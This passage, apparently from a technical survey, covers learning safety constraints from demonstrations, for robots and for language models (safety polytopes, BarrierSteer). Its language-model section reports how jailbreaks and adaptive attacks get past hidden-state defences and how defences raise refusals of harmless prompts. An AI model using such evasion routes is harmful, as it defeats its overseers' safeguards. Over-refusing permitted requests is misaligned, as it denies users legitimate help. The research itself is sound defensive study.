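In one navigation task, the true and the learned rule were as follows, with each colour standing for the distance to the nearest area of that colour:

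- true rule: always red > 0.2, and blue > 0.25 until green < 0.08
- learned rule: (always red > 0.205, and blue > 0.267) until green < 0.081

A person can read this formula and check each number, unlike the weights of a neural network. The learned distances from red and blue are slightly too strict. The last number is too permissive, because it lets an agent enter blue after coming within 0.0805 of green, which is not quite as close as the true constraint requires.

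Cho and colleagues measured such errors by counting how many of the trajectories that satisfied the learned formula broke the true one. The share was 1.3% for this rule, zero for a rule about wiping a surface with enough force, 11.2% for a rule about keeping a peg in contact with a hole, and 18.5% for a rule about visiting three areas in order.

Policies in new environments did worse, because they did not always satisfy even the learned formula. The peg rule was learned from simulated holes tilted by at most 10 degrees. With holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, 63.3% of trajectories broke the true rule. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict count, in which a single violating time step makes the whole trajectory count as a violation, and partly to a training procedure that allows small violations in return for more reward. The violations were small on average, and the other methods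 they tested broke the rule in more than 85% of trajectories. A real robot arm inserted the peg into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees, after up to four hours of further practice on each.

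## Language models: safety limits in internal representations

A rule against helping people commit crimes is hard to write down, and a language model can violate it in many different wordings. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) therefore places limits on the model's internal activity instead of its words. Its system, the safety polytope (SaP), uses linear limits like the budgets that CoCoRL infers from safe drivers. But SaP fits its limits to texts labelled safe or unsafe, and there is no proof that everything inside them is safe.

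### From a text to a point in space

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state at the latest token contains information about the user's request and the answer so far, so it can play the same role as a robot's position.

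SaP takes the hidden state h from one layer and converts it into features z = g(h), where g is a small trained network. A text counts as safe if its features satisfy K inequalities:

φ₁ · z ≤ ξ₁, φ₂ · z ≤ ξ₂, …, φ_K · z ≤ ξ_K

Each inequality excludes everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the remaining region is a convex polytope. Training adjusts the boundaries and g together. It penalizes safe examples that exceed a limit or come too close to one, and unsafe examples that do not exceed any limit by a set margin. It does not change the language model.

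Chen and colleagues tried between 1 and 60 limits and found that the defence stopped improving at about 20 to 30. Individual limits came to specialize in different kinds of harm, even when the training data did not name the kinds.

The labels are coarser than the limits they are used to infer. In the usual procedure, as described in *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), each response has a single label, which every token in it inherits. The polite opening of a harmful answer therefore becomes an unsafe example too, whereas the grid method concluded only that a lower-cost trajectory contained at least one unsafe cell.

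While the model writes, SaP checks each hidden state. If one breaks a limit, SaP searches for the nearest hidden state that meets all the limits, and the model continues from there. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which also serve as its features, and the limits are z₁ ≤ 3 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 5. The point (4, 3) breaks both limits, so SaP moves it to (3, 2). The point (1, 2) meets both, so it stays where it is. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so SaP searches by gradient descent. When Tran and colleagues timed the search with 100 steps, it took 191 milliseconds per corrected token. The correction only changes which tokens are likely to come next, so the model may still write something harmful.

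### Attacks before and after

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Chen and colleagues reported that SaP made jailbreaks from HarmBench, a standard collection of attacks, succeed less often while preserving the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Tran and colleagues retrained SaP on four models to compare it with their own method, BarrierSteer. They trained on 320 harmful behaviours and tested on 80 others. Training and testing used the same nine attack methods, which ranged from plain requests and human-written jailbreaks to prompts optimized by a program. For testing only, they added a tenth, adaptive method that optimizes its prompts against the defended model. The table shows results without and with SaP.

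| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 8.0% | 70% → 67% | 28.0% → 33.3% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 23.9% | 74% → 70% | 20.4% → 15.6% | 64.2% → 64.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 6.9% | 72% → 76% | 41.6% → 38.7% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 5.4% | 62% → 63% | 27.6% → 29.5% | 24.9% → 12.6% |

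SaP cut the success of the known attacks by more than half on three models but made almost no difference to the adaptive attack. These figures come from a paper on a competing method, BarrierSteer, although Tran and colleagues also varied the strength of SaP's corrections and found that SaP still did worse.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the only large loss was in maths on Qwen2-1.5B. BarrierSteer caused about as large a loss there, as did two simpler methods that push hidden states along a fixed direction or remove that direction. The cause may therefore be something these interventions share, rather than the polytope in particular.

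### Unsafe texts inside the limits

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) trains a polytope with 36 limits on hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B. On test examples from the same dataset, 5.2% of the unsafe texts fell within all the limits and 6.8% of the safe texts fell outside at least one. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers who know SaP's limits can find successful jailbreaks that stay within them. Such a polytope is therefore not a conservative estimate of the safe set.

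CoCoRL's proof assumes that the designer fixes the features in advance and that every true cost is a weighted sum of them. SaP learns its features from the same labels as its limits. Separating the training examples well therefore shows only that some features can separate those examples, and these features may not capture a new kind of harm. SaP also returns a single polytope without checking whether others that separate the same examples would classify a new text differently.

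The unsafe examples help with detection because the learner does not have to infer what is forbidden from a demonstrator's detours. However, they cannot enlarge a guaranteed-safe set when the features are fixed, the safe region is known to be convex, and the number of limits is unrestricted. The smallest region that fits the data is then the convex hull of the safe examples, which already excludes every unsafe example. Similarly, lower-cost trajectories could not enlarge the robot arm's box.

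BarrierSteer does come with a theorem. It replaces the flat limits with neural barrier functions b₁, …, b_K, which should be positive or zero at safe hidden states, and merges them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κ b₁(h)) + … + e^(−κ b_K(h)) )

B is never larger than the smallest of the barriers, so if B is at least zero, all of them are. The merged region is thus conservative with respect to the learned regions. With κ = 100 and two barriers both equal to 0.005, for example, B is about −0.002, and the program corrects a hidden state that satisfies both barriers. By the theorem, each correction satisfies the barrier condition for B under a simplified one-step model of how hidden states change. Tran and colleagues state that they assume the learned regions match real harm, and that the guarantee concerns hidden states and not the generated text.

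BarrierSteer reduced the success rates of the nine known attacks to between 0% and 1.3%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and 25% on Qwen2-1.5B. Making the corrections ten times stronger on Qwen2-1.5B lowered the adaptive attack's success rate to 13%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 29% to 60% and the MMLU score dropped from 55.7% to 50.2%.

### What safe examples alone would require

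To build a guaranteed-safe set for a language model from safe texts alone, a designer would first need features in which harm is linear, or at least in which the safe region is convex. CoCoRL needs little extra to meet this condition, because choosing between two safe drivers by coin toss gives an expected cost equal to the average of theirs. Averaging two hidden states doesn't mix two texts in this way. The result may represent a third, harmful text, just as the average of two safe positions was at the tree.

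A designer could avoid this problem by treating each version of a language model as a policy and counting features of its answers over many conversations. The coin-toss argument would then apply, but only to averages, so a model that occasionally gives very harmful answers could stay within the budget.

The evidence on whether harm is linear in hidden states is mixed. Uehara and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With these features, two flat limits were the best choice for 12 of 14 categories of harm on Qwen3.5-9B, and accuracy was about 95% to 99% in nearly every category. However, all the test examples came from the same English dataset as the training examples, and accuracy can fall sharply on other datasets. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), simple classifiers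 trained on hidden states exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, which suggests that they had learned superficial patterns.

Curved boundaries also fit somewhat better than flat ones. When Tran and colleagues replaced their neural barriers with linear ones, the share of harmful responses rose from 0.9% to 2.9%, compared with 22.8% for the undefended model. Uehara and colleagues enclosed the unsafe texts in cones and reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for a polytope, although they attribute the polytope's lower score to its limits having unequal scales.

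If the unsafe texts fill a cone, the convex hull of safe texts can contain unsafe ones. For example, suppose the unsafe texts fill a wedge that opens to the right from the origin, with its edges at 45 degrees. Then (1, 2) and (1, −2) are both safe, but their midpoint, (1, 0), is unsafe. In the single model for all categories, 27 of the 36 cones stayed narrower than the region on one side of a flat boundary.

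Even if the safe region is convex, the convex hull of known safe texts could be useless in so many dimensions. The sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features, but the hull of 10,000 safe texts spans at most 9,999 dimensions. The hull therefore has no volume in the feature space, and practically every new text would fall outside it unless hidden states occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates.

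The designer would also need examples known to be safe. Labels come from human annotators or automated classifiers, and one harmful text mislabeled as safe would extend the hull into the unsafe region. Some texts can't be labeled correctly from their words alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues mention a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could send the same message, and the model would compute the same hidden state for both.

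Finally, users would have to accept that the model refuses some harmless requests. When Uehara and colleagues tested their polytope on Qwen2-1.5B with 482 prompts, the share of harmful prompts blocked rose only from 82.4% to 84.1%, while the share of helpful ones allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce SaP's false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake. SaP initially flagged 3% of these prompts and 73% of jailbreaks. After they added similar harmless prompts to its training data, it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts and 41% of jailbreaks.

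Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' own detector comes closer to learning from safe examples alone. It keeps a reference collection of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At every layer, it ranks the whole collection by distance from the new prompt and records how highly the nearest harmless prompts rank. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of these ranks. The user chooses the false-alarm rate, and at 5% the method caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama2-7B.

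The user sets the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, and testing then measures the share of attacks that get through. A conservative estimate has the opposite priorities. Its guaranteed-safe set lets no harmful text through, and its refusal rate depends on the examples.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) derives a limit from typical behaviour instead of examples labelled as harmful. The method uses a direction v in hidden-state space that points from the model playing other characters to the model acting as its usual helpful assistant. If a hidden state's component along v falls below a floor τ, the method raises it to τ and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability benchmarks.

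The floor is a single linear limit, but harmful examples still helped set it. The researchers compared several floors and several groups of layers, and chose the combination with the best balance between harm and ability. The chosen floor is close to the average for the ordinary assistant, so many ordinary responses must fall below it. This would be a serious fault if the limit triggered refusals, but it matters less here because the method only nudges the hidden state.

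The floor also depends on the language of the examples. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the average hidden state of Qwen3-32B when it answered normally in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the floor calibrated on English, and languages with less text on the web tended to be further below it. With a limit learned from safe English behaviour, ordinary behaviour in the other 30 languages would count as a deviation.

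### Rules for language agents

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) is closer to the robotics work because it infers prohibitions from demonstrated behaviour and treats text generation as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The state is the conversation so far, an action adds a token, and each learned cost has its own budget. The framework infers the reward as well as the costs, and needs both good and bad demonstrations.

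Bad demonstrations still leave some ambiguity. In one example, a model gives the wrong capital of France and then insults the user. The label shows that something in the answer is forbidden, but that could be the error, the insult or both. Labelling a rude but correct answer as well would help to separate the two.

The experiments are a small proof of concept. In a text-based navigation game whose danger zones moved after training, the learned constraints led to fewer violations, and a small language model fine-tuned with those constraints committed no violations. The game avoids the hardest part of the problem because its danger zones are marked, so it is always clear whether the agent has broken the rule.

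## How the number and variety of demonstrations limit the safe set

Methods with a containment proof do not need a minimum number of demonstrations to be correct. Even a single safe demonstration yields a guaranteed-safe set, though it may be tiny. If the family of candidate constraints stays the same, each further demonstration can only rule out candidates. The remaining candidates still allow everything that all the earlier ones allowed, so the guaranteed-safe set never shrinks.

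How quickly it grows depends on the family. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Assumed safe set | To reveal all of it, demonstrations must | Demonstrations in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | any set of cells | visit every safe cell | 4, for 17 safe cells |
| Robot arm's hand | box in six dimensions | reach all 12 sides | 7 |
| Quadrotor's turning rates | box in three dimensions | reach all 6 sides | 2 |
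| CoCoRL's driving budgets | convex set in four features | include every corner | about 200 for a high reward |

Random demonstrations are less informative than the ones Chou and colleagues picked for their tests. The learner still recovered the U-shaped obstacle from random demonstrations, but it needed more of them.

### When missing demonstrations make the set wrong

Too few demonstrations normally make the guaranteed-safe set small, which restricts what the robot can do. But if there are too few to reveal that the shape assumed for the constraint is too simple, the set can include unsafe states.

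Suppose the safe part of a floor is L-shaped, with one arm running from x = 0 to 1 and y = 0 to 3, and the other from x = 0 to 3 and y = 0 to 1. The learner assumes the safe part is a rectangle. One demonstrator walks straight up the first arm from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 2.5), and another straight along the second from (0.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 0.5). Neither makes a detour, so the data contain no evidence that any place is forbidden. The smallest rectangle around both paths is a square with sides of 2, and more than half of it lies outside the L.

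After the first demonstration, the learner's set was a short line and was correct. The second made it larger but incorrect. A thousand more walks along either arm would not reveal the error, but one walk from the end of one arm to the end of the other would. That walk has to bend around the inner corner of the L. The straight line between the two ends is shorter, so it must contain an unsafe state. But any rectangle that contains both ends also contains the whole line, so no rectangle fits the data, and the learner can detect that its assumption was false. Lower-cost trajectories could not enlarge the robot arm's guaranteed-safe box, but they can show that the safe set is not a box.

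### The smallest set that contains the examples

Learning theorists call this kind of problem learning from positive examples, because every example lies inside the set being learned. The only cautious estimate is the smallest set in the assumed family that contains all the examples. The true safe set might be exactly this one, so any state added to it could be unsafe.

A smallest set exists if the overlap of any sets in the family also belongs to the family. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property, which Chou and colleagues use to find guaranteed sets quickly. Convex sets and the family of all possible sets have it too. Discs do not, because two discs can overlap in the shape of a lens. For discs, the guaranteed-safe set is still the overlap of all the candidates, but it is not itself a candidate.

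To see how much the family matters, suppose the true safe set is a square and the learner observes states drawn uniformly at random from it. The table gives the average share of the square that the learner can guarantee is safe.

| Safe states observed | If any set is possible | If the set is convex | If the set is an upright box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 0% | 63% | 82% |
| 200 | 0% | 93% | 98% |

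The first column stays at zero because separate points have no area. The differences between the columns grow with the number of dimensions. Two states in opposite corners are enough to recover a six-dimensional safe set that is known to be a box, but recovering the same set takes all 64 corners if it is known only to be convex. Even when the set is known to be a box, 20 random states recover only 55% of its volume on average. Demonstrations that reach the limits of the safe set are much more informative than random ones, because the states at the edge determine the set.

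The pattern is different when the unsafe set is a box. The safe set is then everything outside the box, and the overlap of two such safe sets has two boxes missing. From safe states alone, the learner could guarantee only the visited states, since a tiny obstacle could be anywhere else. Here the lower-cost trajectories do enlarge the guaranteed-safe set, as they did after the point robot's single detour, because the learner can use them to infer where the only obstacle must be.

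### Only the outer shell of an obstacle

A learner that assumes nothing about an obstacle's shape cannot prove that the whole inside of a large obstacle is unsafe, even with unlimited demonstrations. Chou and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a system moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, every state that the learner can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the obstacle's boundary.

A lower-cost trajectory contains at least one unsafe state, but the learner can identify an unsafe state only if all the others on the trajectory are known to be safe. Those include the states immediately before and after it, so the unsafe state is at most one step away from a safe state, and the boundary runs between them.

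For a square obstacle with sides of length 4, the shell makes up 44% of the area if steps can be up to 0.5 long, and 10% if they can be up to 0.1 long. For continuous movement, the shell shrinks to the boundary. The theorem sets no such limit on safe states, since a demonstrator can prove that any safe state is safe by passing through it.

An undecided interior is harmless to a robot whose steps are no longer than Δx. The robot would have to land in the shell before it could get deep inside the obstacle, so a planner given the whole shell could keep the robot out of the interior by avoiding the shell. A robot with longer steps might jump over the shell.

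However, the learner rarely finds the whole shell. A system that cannot easily change course can reach less of it, and under some cost functions, the demonstrator has no reason to reveal the rest.

Assuming a shape for the obstacle lets the learner mark states deeper than the shell as unsafe. Chou and colleagues proved in 2019 that it can mark at most the states that would have to be unsafe if the entire shell were known to be unsafe. If the obstacle is assumed to be a box, this limit is the entire box. If it could also be a box with a hollow centre, the interior may remain undecided.

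### Why straight walls reveal little

Demonstrators who minimize path length reveal almost nothing about the middle of a long, straight wall. Suppose the wall is more than two steps thick, and a trajectory enters it for exactly one state and is otherwise safe. The states before and after that one are then on the same side of the wall. Moving the unsafe state to the midpoint between them makes the trajectory shorter and completely safe. The demonstration is the shortest safe path, so it is at most as long as this corrected trajectory. The original trajectory is therefore longer than the demonstration, so the learner cannot conclude that it was unsafe.

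The argument fails near a corner, because the two neighbours can be on different sides of the obstacle with their midpoint inside it. The learner can therefore identify unsafe states around corners, where shortest paths bend, but not along the edges between corners. This is why the cells beside the long edges of the U stayed undecided after eleven demonstrations.

Methods based on the KKT conditions have the same difficulty. A demonstrator who walks straight along a wall would walk the same way if the wall were not there. Moving the path into the wall would not lower its cost, so the wall's multiplier can be zero, and the conditions hold with or without the wall.

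A different cost can reveal walls. If the demonstrator also wanted to stay close to something behind the wall, the wall would constrain every step along it. The robot arm's cost had a similar effect. Chou and colleagues leave open which costs reveal the most about a constraint. A suitable shape can also make up for an uninformative cost. If the constraint is a box, for example, its corners determine its edges.

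### How many demonstrations CoCoRL needs

CoCoRL's policies are safe from the first demonstration, but a small hull may not contain a policy that earns high reward on a new task. Lindner and colleagues derive how many demonstrations are enough to avoid this loss of reward. They assume that every reward is a weighted sum of the features, every demonstrator is optimal, and the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards.

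The true safe set then has flat faces and a finite number of corners, and for each reward, one of the corners is a best safe policy. If an earlier demonstrator has already been at the right corner for the new task, CoCoRL loses nothing. For a safe set with at most N corners, the theorem states that the probability of losing any reward is at most δ after

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

demonstrations. With n limits and d features, N is roughly n to the power of d/2, rounded down. Five limits and four features give 5² = 25 corners, and for δ = 0.05 the formula asks for about 3,100 demonstrations. Twenty limits and ten features give 20⁵ = 3.2 million corners and more than a billion demonstrations.

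A shortcut in the proof accounts for most of the 3,100 demonstrations. Suppose a share p of all rewards favours a corner. CoCoRL loses reward at that corner only if the new task favours it, which has probability p, and none of the k demonstrators did, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of a loss is therefore at most the sum of p(1 − p)ᵏ over all corners. For all but the rarest corners, the proof replaces the first p with 1. Keeping that p reduces the number of demonstrations from 3,100 to 184.

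The table shows the number of demonstrations for δ = 0.05 under the published formula, under the same argument without the shortcut, and in the simple case where rewards favour all corners equally often.

| Corners | Published formula | Without the shortcut | All corners equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,840 | 118 | 47 |
| 25 | 3,100 | 184 | 74 |
| 3.2 million | 1.15 billion | 24 million | 9.6 million |

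The driving test had four features and four limits, so its safe set has about 16 corners. The formula gives a requirement of about 1,840 demonstrations, but CoCoRL earned a high reward with about 200. This comparison is rough because the test did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The drivers' rewards were not weighted sums of the four features, and the program that optimized their driving was imperfect. A high average reward is also a weaker goal than losing nothing on 95% of tasks.

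Even so, a ninefold gap suggests that worst-case bounds are a poor guide for planning data collection. Such a bound has to hold for the least favourable distribution of rewards, and every simplification in its proof can make it larger. It shows that some finite number of demonstrations is enough, but the method may need far fewer than the bound.

Another experiment by Lindner and colleagues suggests that the number of limits matters less than the formula implies. With four features, doubling the limits would quadruple the formula's estimate of the number of corners. The experiment averaged results over 100 versions of a single-state world with random limits and rewards. CoCoRL needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of limits made no noticeable difference.

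Lindner and colleagues also give a bound for noisy demonstrators, who choose a safe policy with a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its total reward. The larger β is, the more strongly they prefer rewarding policies. The required number becomes

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − exp(−βd/(1 − γ)))

With β = 1, four features, γ = 0.9 and 25 corners, this is about 10¹⁸ demonstrations. A billion drivers each making ten trips a day would take more than 250,000 years to provide them.

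This number comes from the exponential. The proof allows for a demonstrator's total reward to be as high as d/(1 − γ) = 40 and uses the lowest probability any corner could then have, e⁻⁴⁰. But the paper defines rewards as between 0 and 1 per step, so the discounted total cannot exceed 10. Replacing 40 with 10 reduces the requirement to about 137,000.

The formula can also underestimate the number of demonstrations needed. With β = 0.01, demonstrators choose almost at random, yet the formula gives only six demonstrations for 25 corners. The proof treats a probability density as if it were a probability. If policies can vary continuously, a noisy demonstrator practically never chooses a policy exactly at a corner, so the hull can approach the true safe set but will almost certainly fall slightly short of it. The bound is therefore an unreliable estimate, but the proof that the hull is safe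 does not use it.

Neither theorem applies when the new task differs in kind from the demonstrated ones, as when the drivers only turned and the new policy had to go straight. More demonstrations of the same tasks may then add nothing useful, but demonstrations of other tasks can help, as they did in Kim and colleagues' maze.

### Choosing the next demonstration

If some demonstrations reveal much more than others, the learner can ask for the ones it needs. Qiu and colleagues do this with GP-ACL, an algorithm that builds on the earlier method of fitting a Gaussian process to the points where demonstrations touch the constraint. Each round has five steps:

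1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the demonstrations so far.
2. Draw several random functions from it, each of which describes one plausible obstacle.
3. On the boundary of each plausible obstacle, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose starts and goals from which the shortest safe path should touch the obstacle at that point.
5. Collect the new demonstrations, add them to the data and repeat.

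The fourth step has to overcome the problem with straight walls, because the learner can infer nothing from a path that does not bend. If the boundary bulges outward at the chosen point, the algorithm draws a line slightly inside the obstacle, parallel to the boundary at that point, in the direction where the obstacle is widest. It places the start and goal on this line, just beyond the obstacle on either side, so the demonstrator has to curve around the bulge. If the boundary curves inward, this may not work, and a line at right angles to the boundary is better. The direction of the curve is unknown, so the learner requests demonstrations for both cases.

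The table shows how often the learned constraint misclassified a state in simulation. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues chose starts and goals at random.

| System and obstacle | Errors, random choice | Errors, GP-ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first curved obstacle | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| Unicycle, second curved obstacle | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Unicycle, third curved obstacle | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 5.8% | 0.8% |
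| Point robot with momentum, rectangle | 3.1% | 2.4% |

Most of the errors that GP-ACL avoided were close to the obstacle's boundary. It improved least on the rectangle, where it removed only about a quarter of the point robot's errors, compared with 52% to 87% on three curved obstacles. The rectangle's straight edges may be part of the reason, although a smooth Gaussian process also has trouble with sharp corners. Qiu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a real seven-joint arm. They report fewer errors than with random choice but give no error rates, because seven dimensions are hard to sample.

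These error rates count both safe states marked as unsafe and unsafe states marked as safe, so they do not show whether the learned safe set lies inside the true one. The Gaussian process does not guarantee that it does. The requested demonstrations can also be unsafe. The algorithm accepts most starts and goals if the model gives them at least a 55% probability of being safe, and for some it requires only 30%. It may therefore select a start inside the obstacle, and a human demonstrator would have to refuse the request.

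Letting the learner choose which tasks are demonstrated could also help the methods that have a containment proof. Those proofs require the demonstrations to be safe but not random, so this choice doesn't weaken the guarantee. Lindner and colleagues suggest starting from the policies that CoCoRL cannot classify as safe or unsafe. In the earlier example with three drivers, the learner would ask for a demonstration from a fourth driver who gains from both speeding and tailgating.

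## What suboptimal and unsafe demonstrators do to the guarantee

Every containment proof assumes that the demonstrators obeyed the constraint. Some also assume that they were efficient, because the learner treats a detour as evidence of a prohibition. But people also take detours because they overlook a shortcut, struggle with a joystick or keep more distance than they need. A learner that misreads such a detour marks safe states as unsafe. This can lead it to certify a dangerous state as safe, even though the initial error seems cautious.

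### How a false "unsafe" becomes a false "safe"

Suppose a 3-metre beam has fallen along a fence and blocks any gate it covers. The fence has gates at 2, 6 and 8 metres, and the beam lies from 7 to 10. The learner knows the beam's length but not its position. A demonstrator overlooks the gate at 2 and crosses at 6, which makes the trip 11 metres long instead of 10.2.

If the learner assumes that the demonstrator took the shortest safe trip, it infers that the beam covers the gate at 2. The beam must then start between −1 and 2, so all of it lies between −1 and 5. Every remaining candidate leaves the gate at 8 open, so the learner certifies that gate as safe, but the beam actually blocks it and a robot that relies on the certificate will hit the beam.

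The containment proof requires the true constraint to be among the candidates, but the false label has removed it. The learner sees no sign of the error because many beam positions still fit the data.

The error spreads because there is only one beam, so evidence that it lies in one place is evidence against every other place. An error about a speed limit does not spread in this way. Suppose a timid driver holds 50 km/h where the limit is 100, and the learner assumes that the trip takes at most 20% longer than the fastest legal one. The learner wrongly infers that speeds above 60 are illegal, but it still certifies only speeds up to 50, all of which are legal.

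The table shows what each kind of demonstrator does to the guaranteed-safe set.

| Guaranteed-safe set | Inefficient but safe demonstrator | Demonstrator who breaks the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Visited cells of a grid | correct | includes the forbidden cells on the demonstrator's path |
| Smallest box around the visited states | correct | stretches to include the violation |
| States outside a box-shaped obstacle | may include part of the obstacle | may include part of the obstacle |
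| Convex hull of demonstrated policies | correct | stretches towards the unsafe policy |

Inefficiency can still affect coverage. On a grid, a demonstrator who wanders visits more cells and so enlarges the guaranteed-safe set. With the convex hull of Lindner and colleagues, timid demonstrators reduce coverage. In the earlier example, the limits on speeding and tailgating were both 4, and drivers at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) revealed half of the safe set. If the second and third drivers had only gone up to 2, everything in the hull would still be safe, but it would cover only an eighth of the safe set.

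### Discarding trajectories that are only slightly cheaper

To allow for inefficient demonstrators, the learner can assume bounded suboptimality and keep only the trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ, where δ is the allowed inefficiency. For the 11-metre trip and δ = 0.1, the cutoff is 10 metres. The trip through the gate at 2 is 10.2 metres long, so the learner discards it and no longer produces the false certificate for the gate at 8.

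The user has to choose δ, and too small a value can make the result wrong. The demonstrator's trip was about 8% longer than necessary. With δ = 0.05, the cutoff would be 10.5, and the learner would again conclude that the beam covers the gate at 2. Too large a δ never makes the result wrong, but Chou and colleagues warn that the learner may then learn little. For example, if the point robot from the earlier sections can take steps of any length, its detour at a cost of 4 proves that a circle of radius 1 is unsafe for δ = 0. The radius falls to 0.90 for δ = 0.1 and to 0.58 for δ = 0.5, and for δ = 1 the detour no longer proves any circle unsafe.

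The cutoff discards even more evidence when the learner uses short pieces of a demonstration, which are normally the most informative. The bound applies to the whole trip, and one piece may account for all of the excess cost. Suppose a trip costs 110, the best safe trip costs 100, and the difference comes from a single piece that cost 12 when a safe alternative would have cost 2. If the learner applied the 10% allowance to this piece alone, it would treat every alternative below 10.9 as unsafe, including the safe one. To be correct, it has to apply the cutoff to the whole trip, so it can infer that an alternative to this piece is unsafe only if the alternative costs less than 2.

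### Labels with probabilities

Instead of discarding the trajectories between the cutoff and the demonstration's cost, the learner can treat them as probably unsafe. Chou and colleagues did this in 2018 for people who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. If a demonstration cost c, trajectories below 0.9c counted as certainly unsafe. This assumes that the drivers' costs were at most about 11% above the best possible. For a cost c′ between 0.9c and c, the probability was

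p = 1 − (c′ − 0.9c) / (0.1c)

Under this rule, the trip of 10.2 metres through the gate at 2 would have a 73% probability of being unsafe.

The learner then gives each cell a probability of being unsafe instead of a 0 or a 1, with visited cells set to zero. Along each lower-cost trajectory, the probabilities must add up to at least p, because the expected number of unsafe cells on a trajectory is never smaller than the chance that it contains one. If the gate at 2 is the only unvisited cell on the shorter trip, its probability is at least 73%. With five unvisited cells, about 15% each would be enough.

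These probabilities have no containment guarantee, and they depend on the assumed relationship between cost and safety. The learned map had a higher error in the driving experiment than in any other experiment in the paper. Chou and colleagues had expected this because the rule mislabels some trajectories.

The guaranteed-unsafe cells still lie within a padded version of the obstacle, but the padding is again too large to locate the obstacle with much precision, because the longest trajectory lasted 19.1 seconds.

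### Contradictions and majority votes

Sometimes we can tell from the data that a demonstrator was inefficient. Suppose a careful second demonstrator goes through the gate at 6, even though the shortest route is through the gate at 8. The learner now concludes that the beam covers both 2 and 8. No 3-metre beam can cover both, so the integer program has no solution.

A state counts as certainly safe if no candidate constraint that fits the data makes it unsafe. If no candidate fits the data, every state passes this test and also the corresponding test for being certainly unsafe. The program must therefore first check that at least one candidate fits.

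Chou and colleagues resolve contradictions with slack variables. Each lower-cost trajectory gets a variable that is 1 if the learner enforces the requirement that the trajectory contain an unsafe state, and 0 if it drops the requirement. The learner then looks for the constraint that satisfies as many of these requirements as possible.

This is a majority vote, which can be wrong. One false label at 2 and one correct label at 8 produce a tie. If another demonstrator also overlooks the gate at 2, the program drops the correct label, and the learner again certifies the gate at 8 as safe. The votes are also not independent, because a single inefficient demonstration can yield hundreds of lower-cost trajectories that all contain the same mistake.

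Chou and colleagues used slack variables and the 0.9 cutoff in a human-demonstrator version of their 2019 arm experiment. A person in virtual reality gave five demonstrations by dragging the hand of a simulated seven-joint arm from given starts to given goals. The hand had to stay inside a box of about 1.0 by 1.3 by 1.1 units. It could tilt by up to about 7 degrees in either direction about two axes and turn freely about the third.

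After the first few demonstrations, the learner wrongly marked some of these free rotations as unsafe. The researchers attribute this to the gaps between recorded points and to their imperfect knowledge of how inefficient the demonstrations were. In the fifth demonstration, the hand turned almost to both ends of its range, which removed most of the error. The guaranteed-safe set never contained an unsafe state and eventually matched the true safe set closely.

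This is good evidence that the method can handle ordinary human movements when the safe set is a box. It does not show that slack variables protect the guaranteed-safe set in general, because here that set depends only on the visited states. With an unknown obstacle, as in the beam example, the same kind of false label could put part of the obstacle in the guaranteed-safe set.

### Locally and globally optimal demonstrations

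The demonstrator at the fence could not have shortened the trip through the gate at 6 with any small change, but a completely different route was better. The trip was therefore locally optimal but not globally optimal.

Methods that use the KKT conditions assume only that demonstrations are locally optimal, so they support no conclusion about the gate at 2 and do not certify the gate at 8.

Under this weaker assumption, fewer states may be provably unsafe. Chou and colleagues prove that, given all possible demonstrations and lower-cost trajectories, any state that can be proved unsafe by assuming local optimality can also be proved unsafe by assuming global optimality. Every globally optimal trajectory is also locally optimal, so the stronger assumption only adds conditions that the candidates have to meet.

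They illustrate the difference with three two-dimensional examples, in each of which the learner assumes a single box-shaped obstacle:

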